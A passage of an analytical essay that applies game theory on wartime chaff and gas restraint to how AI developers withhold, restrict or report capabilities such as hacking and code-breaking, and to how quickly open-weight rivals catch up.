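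Other omissions favour using Window. Portal assumed that both sides would have chaff from the first day, but the Germans took about 75 days to reply after Hamburg, and during such a delay the first user gains without being harmed in return. With the same delay, the Germans would have had chaff for only the last 30 of the 105 days he considered. If their losses were spread evenly, chaff would have saved them four or five aircraft instead of 16.

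The number of British aircraft that chaff saved was also uncertain. Between July and November, Bomber Command lost about 107 fewer aircraft than it would have lost at the Ruhr loss rate. That is less than half of Portal's figure, which covered a slightly shorter period, but still several times the harm he expected.

The rule doesn't require an owner to consider anyone but himself, so a government can follow it correctly and still do something terrible. It gives no weight to the people of Hamburg, whose deaths a British calculation would count, if at all, as part of the gain.

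### When the threat of a reply is enough

So far we have assumed that the rival replies with some probability. If both sides are deciding whether to hold back, and each can see what the other does, the threat of a reply may deter the first side from acting at all.

The usual model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by using a capability, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both use it than if neither does. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of course notes from Northwestern University, gives each player 2 points if both hold back and 1 if both use the capability. If only one uses it, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. If they play only once, both will use it.

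Suppose instead that they play for an unlimited number of rounds, and that each holds back until the other stops doing so, then never holds back again. Keeping to this bargain earns a player 2 points in every round, while breaking it earns 3 points once and 1 in every round afterwards. If a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, keeping the bargain is worth 20 points and breaking it 12. If it is worth only 0.3, keeping the bargain is worth about 2.9 points and breaking it 3.4, so the bargain fails.

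Call the payoff for using the capability alone T, for mutual restraint R and for mutual use P. Restraint can hold if the discount factor, the same quantity as w in Axelrod and Iliev's model, is at least

(T − R) ÷ (T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a player gains by breaking the bargain, and the bottom is how far the payoff falls once the other player replies. With the numbers above, the fraction is (3 − 2) ÷ (3 − 1), or one half.

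The two players must also expect to go on playing. If they know which round is the last, neither has any reason to hold back in it, since no punishment can follow. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Milder punishments work only if the players are more patient. If the injured player retaliates for only two rounds, the minimum discount factor is about 0.62, according to Northwestern University.

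A long copying lag also makes restraint harder, because the same punishment comes later and so counts for less. If the other player needs two rounds to reply, the player who breaks the bargain gets 3 in both, and the discount factor has to be at least 0.71 (the square root of one half). With a lag of four rounds, it has to be at least 0.84.

### Why chaff in 1943 was a different game

In the table of bombers saved, each side gains by using chaff whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But Britain, which had the larger bomber force, also gained if both used it, so German retaliation was not much of a punishment. Putting Portal's figures into the condition gives Britain a minimum discount factor of (230 − 0) ÷ (230 − 214), or about 14. A discount factor cannot be greater than 1, so no amount of British patience would have been enough to sustain a bargain not to use chaff. For Germany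 the minimum is 16 ÷ 230, or 0.07, so even a very impatient German government should have been glad to keep such a bargain.

If only aircraft are counted, the two sides can never be in a prisoner's dilemma, because whatever one gains the other loses. An exchange can hurt both only if each minds the damage at home more than it values the damage it does to the enemy. Morrison probably did. But even with a discount factor of 0.9, Britain would have had reason to hold back only if the total harm from German chaff in those three and a half months had equalled the loss of at least 256 bombers, sixteen times what Portal allowed.

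The answer would have been different earlier in the war. In August 1940 the Luftwaffe was the stronger bombing force and Britain had more to lose if both sides used chaff, which supports Harris's later remark that using Window then would have been idiotic. The advantage moved from one side to the other as their bomber forces changed, so neither withholding chaff nor using it was the better choice throughout the war.

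A threat also has to reach the other side, and Germany never made one. Even if the incentives had favored a bargain, the two governments had done almost nothing to make it possible.

### Why gas stayed unused

Poison gas came much closer to fitting the model. Both sides had it throughout the war, and neither used it against the other in battle in Europe, although after the First World War most people had expected them to.

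Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, writes that the German army and its chemists had no qualms about gas. But many of the newest agents were not ready to deliver when war broke out. Germany then won quickly without them, and a growing shortage of raw materials gave it another reason to put gas aside. Fear of Allied retaliation also had a significant influence, at least on the armed forces. As with German chaff, deterrence explains only part of the restraint, because the weapon was also inconvenient.

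Allied policy on gas was clearer. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of the subject, says that Allied use was always going to depend on the enemy using gas first. Italy had used it in Ethiopia in 1936, and Japan used it in China. Neither victim could retaliate on a comparable scale, so the attackers ran much less risk of being gassed themselves. This is what one would expect if fear of retaliation did much to deter gas warfare in Europe.

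The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes the restraint on gas as a largely tacit agreement and asks why it ruled out gas entirely. The two sides might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for defenders, or only after a warning, and some of those limits might have been fairer. But each side could guess that the other had "no gas" in mind, while any of the partial limits would have raised questions about exactly where the line lay. Enemies who cannot discuss such questions may not get a second chance to agree.

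Every European participant in the war had also signed a treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Schelling did not think the treaty explained much by itself. In passages from his *Arms and Influence* reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he argues that the protocol gave governments an agreement they could keep if they chose, and that only the threat of retaliation in kind could enforce it. He adds that moral obligation was "notably absent among many participants" in that war.

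A rule of "no chaff" would have been as simple as one of "no gas", since strips are either dropped or not, but it lacked the conditions that would have let both sides recognise it. Gas had been used in an earlier war and banned by treaty, and each side knew that the other had stocks. Chaff was secret, nobody had used it in Europe, and both sides were already jamming each other's radar by other means. An officer who saw no strips on the ground could not tell whether the enemy was following a rule, was short of strips or had not thought of using them.

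Using gas also risked a different kind of harm from using chaff. A government that started using gas had to expect gas attacks on its own troops and perhaps its own cities, and could not be confident of coming out ahead. Schelling suggests that governments sometimes accept a limited defeat rather than break a rule like the one against gas, because once it is gone they may not find another in time to stop the war from widening. Chaff did not carry that risk, because Britain and Germany were already bombing each other's cities.

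### What to show and what to hide

A capability can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but that knowledge may let the rival counter or copy it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but does not tell the Americans. That machine would have worked whether or not the Americans knew about it, but many real capabilities stop working once the enemy understands them. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviet Union, the tracking became much less effective, and the Americans took years to recover part of what they had lost.

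Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes have good reason to reveal secret capabilities, though most earlier writers thought they had little. States are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and doubt that the rival can respond effectively. In 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released recordings of the pilots' radio traffic to show that the Soviet government was lying about it. This revealed that the Americans were listening, but the method was not unique, changing the Soviet communications would have been expensive, and the Soviet air defence forces were slow to change anything. By contrast, the United States never hinted to the Soviet Union about Canopy Wing, an alleged programme to disrupt Soviet military command, because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed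 the weaknesses cheaply.

Window had features of both cases. The Germans could copy it once they picked up a strip, which was a reason to keep it secret, but they took much longer to build a reliable filter against it, which favoured using it. Green and Long mainly discuss an enemy who counters a capability. An enemy who adopts it is a separate danger, and *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) examines how such technology spreads.

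An owner may be able to avoid the choice by revealing what a capability does without revealing how it works. Green and Long think the United States managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft were hard to detect while feeding it misleading details about why. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach more generally but admits that it is hard to judge how much to reveal.

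Britain could not have told the Germans that it was able to blind their Würzburg radar while keeping chaff secret, because their engineers would have guessed the method. Britain also had little to gain from a warning in 1943, since it expected to come out ahead if both sides used chaff.

Germany needed deterrence because it had far more to lose than Britain if both sides used chaff. Its best hope was to persuade the British that German bombers were ready to respond in kind. That would have required a stock of chaff, crews trained to drop it and some way of letting the British know. Instead, the German authorities had forbidden their own people to discuss the subject.

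Secrecy can also make a capability less effective for its owner. Holmes points out that a weapon nobody may practise with is likely to disappoint when it is used. The British nearly had this problem with Window, because they had neglected its production while they waited to use it.

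## What AI developers withhold and what they report

In 1942 Britain could either drop Window or keep it in store, and dropping it would show the Germans how to make it. A company with a powerful AI model has more choices. It can use the model only inside the company, sell access to it, let anyone download it, or announce what it can do while keeping the method secret. Developers often combine these options, and may hide one part of a capability while advertising another. The comparison with chaff is our own, since developers do not cite it when explaining their decisions.

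### Matching chaff to AI

| | Chaff in 1942 and 1943 | An AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Having it | A stock of strips of the right size, and crews to drop them | A trained model that can do the task, and enough computing power to run it |
| Using it | Dropping strips over enemy territory | Running the model on the task, or letting customers do so |
| Revealing it | Leaving strips on the ground | Publishing a score, a result, a method or the model itself |
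| Copying it | Cutting strips to suit the other side's radar | Training a model with the same ability, or stealing one |
| Replying in kind | German chaff over England | A rival's use or release of the same ability |

Developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it, so it can be hard to say whether a company has a capability. The Chinese company Moonshot AI found that one of its models was getting better at breaking into software during training. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, and that the skill came with general training in coding.

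A company may also know how to do something without having spent the money to do it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told US officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Germany was in a similar position with chaff in 1942, when its engineers understood the principle but apparently had no stock of strips.

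The two cases differ most in what use reveals to a rival. The RAF could not use Window over Germany without leaving samples behind, but a developer can run a model inside the company for months, to write code or do research, without giving a rival anything to examine. Such use does little to shorten how long the advantage lasts (in Axelrod and Iliev's terms, it has high stealth), so the owner has no reason to wait. This may be why AI companies tend to use their best models themselves while withholding them from everyone else.

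How much a rival learns by copying also varies more with AI than it did with chaff. A German engineer who measured a British strip knew nearly everything he needed to make his own. Someone who downloads an AI model has a working copy but may not know how to train another. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model, falls between these cases.

The comparison is weakest on retaliation. If Germany had replied with its own chaff, it would have protected bombers attacking Britain. If a company releases a model that is good at hacking and a competitor does the same, the first company may lose customers, but most of the harm falls on people whose computers criminals then attack. Criminals would keep hacking even if a developer held back its model, so a company that keeps a model from them is not practising mutual restraint. Its precautions are more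 like Fred Whipple's efforts to keep the length of the strips secret from manufacturers.

AI developers today withhold things mostly to prevent this kind of misuse. They also keep some things from foreign governments, which could use the same capability against them, and some from competitors. The rule for copying applies in all three cases. The case for withholding depends on how much the developer's decision to release would raise the chance of harm, so a company prevents little by holding back something criminals can already download elsewhere.

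### Holding back a whole model

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a model that wrote more fluent text than its predecessors, but published only a much smaller version of it. The company withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

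OpenAI was trying to keep GPT-2 from propagandists and spammers. It did much less to keep it from other researchers, since it published a paper describing how the model worked. Two graduate students released their own version of the same size in August, before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2. OpenAI's approach was like keeping chaff in storage while publishing most of the instructions for making it. Few people had the skill and money to follow the instructions in 2019, so the delay could still protect the public from misuse by everyone else.

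In 2026, developers do not always decide for themselves whether to hold back a model. VandeHei reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. It is unclear why officials keep this quiet. Their secrecy is similar to that of the British Chiefs of Staff in 1943, who kept their decision on when to use Window out of their normal records.

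Keeping a model unreleased protects it from criminals and competitors better than from states. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work on encryption, and he points out that the companies are responsible for their own security. The British had to protect some strips of chaff and a few reports, but a stolen model could itself do the encryption work for whoever took it.

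### Limiting who may use it

A developer can also release a model only to a chosen group. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected companies and other organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers did. In September OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first restrict its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

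Britain could not have kept Window secret by limiting who used it, because the Germans would have found the strips even if only one trusted RAF squadron had dropped them. By contrast, a software company can use an AI model to find a flaw and repair it without showing anyone the model, although each extra user makes a leak more likely.

The abilities a company has can therefore differ greatly from those it sells. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes government tests of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. The testers compared it with American models after switching off the safeguards that the public versions have. In one set of 41 tasks, the models had to use flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, to make the target computer run code of the attacker's choosing. Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the tasks, while the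 best comparison models succeeded on an average of 20.

This gap was surprising because Kimi K3 did well on more general tests. It may exist because Anthropic's safeguards also kept the skill from a competitor. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, another Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Anthropic's answers, few of those answers would have contained advanced hacking skills.

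If this is right, a limit aimed at criminals also hindered a rival developer. But this explanation rests on an accusation, and there is a simpler one. Moonshot's next model became far better at hacking when the company gave it more training of its own, so Kimi K3 may just have had too little of that training. In that case, the safeguards would have given Anthropic a fairly brief advantage, since a rival could acquire the skill without seeing any of Anthropic's answers.

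Some limits on use are unrelated to misuse. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot let anyone download Kimi K3, but under a licence whose conditions depend on a company's revenue. Those conditions may protect Moonshot's income from large competitors, but a criminal has no reason to obey them.

### Taking out a skill

Moonshot took a different approach with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. A developer cannot recall such a model or watch what people do with it, so it has to take any precautions before release. Moonshot removed material about computer security from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

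Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test. A model received a short hint, the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, and the compiled program with its usual protections switched on. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Maier gives the results for the released version and for a version trained with the security material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds two other models for comparison.

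| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model was still much better than Kimi K3 and had lost only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of a model's skill at hacking seems to come from its ability to read, write and test code, which Moonshot could not remove without spoiling the product.

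In its defence, Moonshot says that it does not want open models to extend what AI can do in hacking, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because developers of closed models can block dangerous requests and close accounts. The comparison with DeepSeek is more relevant. If an attacker could already download a model that solved 85.7 per cent of the tasks, one that solved 81 per cent added little danger, and one that solved 90.5 per cent might not have added much more, which would mean that Moonshot's precaution did not prevent much harm either.

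Each developer in turn can make the same argument, that its model is only slightly better than what people can already download, but the best freely available model will still keep improving.

### Publishing a result or keeping the method

In July 2026 Anthropic published a new attack on HAWK, together with its method. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was a candidate for the standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is choosing to replace methods that a future quantum computer could break. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK significantly. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.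 It also sped up an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. The reduced version mixes the data in seven rounds instead of the full ten.

The case for publishing the attacks was strong. No system in use depended on HAWK or on the shortened AES, so criminals could do nothing with the attacks. Publishing them allowed NIST to avoid adopting a weak standard. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing the new methods. The same discovery would have helped attackers much more a few years later.

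Anthropic's other discovery was of weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

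They were keeping the methods from criminals and hostile states because they feared the weaknesses would be used against everybody. As with chaff, the discovery also threatened its owners, since the companies and their government depend on the same mathematics as everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI are replacing their vulnerable equipment, as Fighter Command did during the wait for Window. They plan to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, having previously allowed several years for the move.

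### The request to pause

The NSA went further and asked for the research itself to stop. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the agency's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Google's work had effectively stopped in November and Anthropic's in October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied, and the joint statement did not mention a pause.

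The agency is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see important findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions because code-breaking matters so much to national security. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that American ones cannot.

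Whether the pause makes sense depends largely on how another country would get the same results. If it would have to steal them, the NSA is right that there should be less to steal. If it would find them independently, the pause mainly delays the people who could warn everyone else. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that independent discovery is likely. But both are American and have some of the best models in the world, so their success does not prove that a Chinese company could do the same. In their statement, they pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries.

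The German ban on chaff research is a warning, because it delayed work on a defence. The pause should do less damage, since a defence already exists. NIST's newer standards use different mathematics, and anyone can adopt them, as the NSA has urged, without knowing what is wrong with the old ones.

There are still drawbacks. One Reuters source said that the pause had set Anthropic's work back nearly two months, at a time when estimates put Chinese models as little as 90 days behind. The government could also classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who would then no longer be allowed to see it. These companies are also among the most likely to find any weakness in the newer standards, but only if they look for one.

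### Keeping evidence from competitors

Anthropic has also withheld information to keep it from competitors. In the autumn of 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, study internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

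This case is the closest to chaff. Anthropic was benefiting from its methods and feared that rivals would copy them if they saw how the methods worked. Unlike the RAF, it could keep its methods secret while still using them.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the missing evidence in November. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide it and accepted that withholding it made METR's findings hard for others to verify. The difficulty is greater because METR thought that much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so other experts might have read it differently.

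METR negotiated some protection against being used to give a misleading impression. It had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic showed METR both the public and private versions of its August risk report. At least one disagreement became public under this arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

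It is hard to know how much of the redaction was for safety. A company has reason not to help others go faster whether it fears AI is advancing too fast or wants to stay ahead, and either motive would have led to the same redactions. White described the information as "highly commercially sensitive", but both motives probably played a part.

### Why developers report capabilities at all

Wartime governments had little to gain from announcing chaff, but an AI developer that kept quiet about its models would soon lose customers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the new model's score on a coding test near the top of the post. It scored 65.7 per cent, against 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Businesses choosing between models want to know these scores, and so do investors. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public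 in 2026, and Axios describes them as trying to persuade Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous.

Developers also publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. Publishing them was voluntary at first, but in 2025 California passed an act that required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Developers could leave out trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they had to describe what kind of material they had removed and why. In the European Union, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models have to evaluate them and report serious incidents to regulators. A law of this kind gives more information to officials than to competitors, which is roughly what Anthropic and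 OpenAI chose to do when they took their discoveries to the government first.

A developer could not keep a released model's abilities secret by publishing nothing, because other people would test it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation publishes scores for competing models side by side. In one of its comparisons of older models, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.6 per cent on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 per cent. A developer may prefer to publish its own figures first, with its own explanation.

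Some reports are warnings, such as the one in August 2026 when OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies told hospitals, water suppliers and others that they had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). People cannot prepare for a danger nobody has described to them. However, a company that calls its own model dangerous is also telling customers that the model is powerful. That does not make the warning false, but it gives outsiders reason to ask for evidence.

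### What a rival learns without the method

A report helps competitors most by showing them that something works. Research is expensive partly because much of it leads nowhere, and a developer that knows a rival has succeeded can spend money on the same problem with more confidence. Knowing that chaff worked would have been almost enough to copy it, since any competent radio engineer could have worked out the rest.

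The joint statement of 5 December revealed a little more than that, and each detail slightly narrowed a rival's search. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so a rival would not need to look for programming errors. They also said that the findings did not affect NIST's newer standards and had nothing to do with Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, a branch of mathematics used in modern cryptography. Since the government advised moving to the newer standards, a rival would probably start with the older methods they replace. The companies had good reasons to disclose all this, as people might have put off adopting the newer standards if they had not known they were safe.

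Their silence about dates makes sense for the same reason. Exact dates would help a rival work out which model found the weaknesses and how long it took. When Anthropic published the attack on HAWK, the 60-hour figure gave competitors an idea of the effort required.

Moonshot revealed more by publishing the results with and without the security material. These showed other developers how much difference the material made on one test and where in training it mattered. Safety researchers can use this to make models less dangerous, but a developer that wants a better hacking model can also use it to decide what to add.

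METR's public conclusions may matter more than any of these. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in research. Competitors learn from this that using AI in research is worth trying, though not how Anthropic did it. Anthropic removed the evidence to avoid speeding up other developers, but the conclusions alone might still speed them up.

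A figure can also mislead when it is reported without details of how it was obtained. Anthropic reported a staff survey suggesting that Mythos made its employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it, and urges the company to say so if it does not take the survey seriously. If the figure is wrong, a competitor that believed it might rush to match an advantage that does not exist.

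A developer can prove some capabilities without explaining them. Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that an attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to check, at least against a weaker version of the scheme, because anyone who has the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. An outsider could also test the attack without seeing the code, by creating a key and challenging the company to forge a signature with it. The AES result is harder to check, since it only makes an existing attack faster. There is no similar test for the claim that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research, which is why METR had to look at the internal evidence.

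## How quickly rivals match a reported AI capability

After Hamburg, the Luftwaffe took about eleven weeks to drop its own chaff. AI developers often match each other's published results at a similar speed. In 2026 the best models anyone could download were mostly two to seven months behind the best that companies sold, depending on the skill and how researchers measured it. Close competitors have sometimes caught up within weeks.

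### How a capability spreads

A rival can acquire a capability in at least seven ways, which differ in how much of the work the rival must do itself.

| Route | What the copier needs | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that it is possible | Skilled researchers, and computing power for experiments | Attempts that lead nowhere |
| Published methods | Enough skill to fill in the gaps, data, and computing power for training | Details and data that the developer left out |
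| Staff who move | Money, and work that attracts good people | Each person knows only part of the method |
| Distillation | Access to the rival's model, and a decent model to train | Blocked accounts, and models the rival does not sell |
| Theft | A way into the rival's systems, and computers to run the model | Security |
| Downloadable weights | Computers to run the model | The size of the model |
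| Independent discovery | Everything the first developer needed | The full cost of the research |

Knowing that something is possible helps rivals match it, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, calls a "four minute mile" effect. Its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a rival program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. After just four weeks of training on 64 graphics chips, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 per cent for AlphaFold 2.

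A rival that had a full description of a new model's method on the day of its release would still have to train its own model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. But the description could save the rival money. Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI) spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, and they could save most of the money they spend on experiments by copying a complete recipe.

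Researchers who change jobs take some of the missing details with them, but they move in both directions. The leading American companies can also pay to keep people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

Distillation probably helps a poorer developer most, and it takes little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 worked answers from its R1 model to train several smaller models. At around 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), that is 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens.

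The results depend on the size of the distilled model. R1 answered 97.3 per cent of questions correctly on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. The largest distilled model scored 94.3 per cent on MATH and 62.1 per cent on GPQA. The smallest still scored 83.9 per cent on MATH but only 33.8 per cent on GPQA, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. Distillation seems to pass on a narrow skill more easily than broad knowledge. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs by a factor of several, but not ten.

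The small amount of data matters for the dispute over whether Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot replied that only 37 days separated the two releases, too few to train a leading model, according to ignacyr's blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. That is a good answer to the charge that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable's answers, but a weaker one to the charge that it used them in a late stage of training. The American official who made the accusation gave no public evidence for either version.

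Anyone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one skips all this work and needs only the computers to run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Thieves and downloaders will fall behind again when the next model comes out, unless they can steal or download that one too.

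### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first of the "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI showed what the model could do but did not publish the method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the lag at 130 days.

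DeepSeek also needed less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. DeepSeek used less partly because it didn't have to find out whether the approach would work.

DeepSeek then published R1's weights and an account of how it had trained the model, so other developers could use both. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but within about four months anyone could download a similar model.

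Better-equipped competitors may have been much faster. Epoch AI reports hearing by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the reasoning method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model then, so comparing public models would not have shown this. OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead would be longer than either figure.

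### Three months or six?

Raschka used an index that combines many tests of general ability. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and 93 days before Raschka wrote on 3 December.

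The figures of 64 and 93 days are both correct, but they measure different things. The copying lag was at most 64 days. It was nearer 52, because Moonshot had released the model on 23 October, according to Constantin, and held back the weights for twelve days. The 93 days are the age of the best open-weight performance as of December, which will keep growing until somebody publishes a better model.

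Epoch AI estimates a lag about twice as long for cybersecurity, at 6 to 7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compares models on an index built from tests of hacking and related skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and two models released in April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

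The estimates differ for several reasons. They cover different skills, and closed models had improved at hacking unusually fast that April. Epoch AI also included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, while Raschka counted only models that anyone could buy. Epoch AI made its comparison before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had removed security material from that model's training, so its lag may well be longer on hacking than on general tests.

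Other measurements mostly fall between the two. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests run in the summer of 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. It may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to carry out a long plan, but the test could not distinguish between these.

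Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR data to compare the length of tasks that models could complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
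| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on a simulated network | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking and related skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
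| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. By AISI's tests, the gap on hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But on Epoch AI's general index, the average lag was around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

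### What a benchmark gap misses

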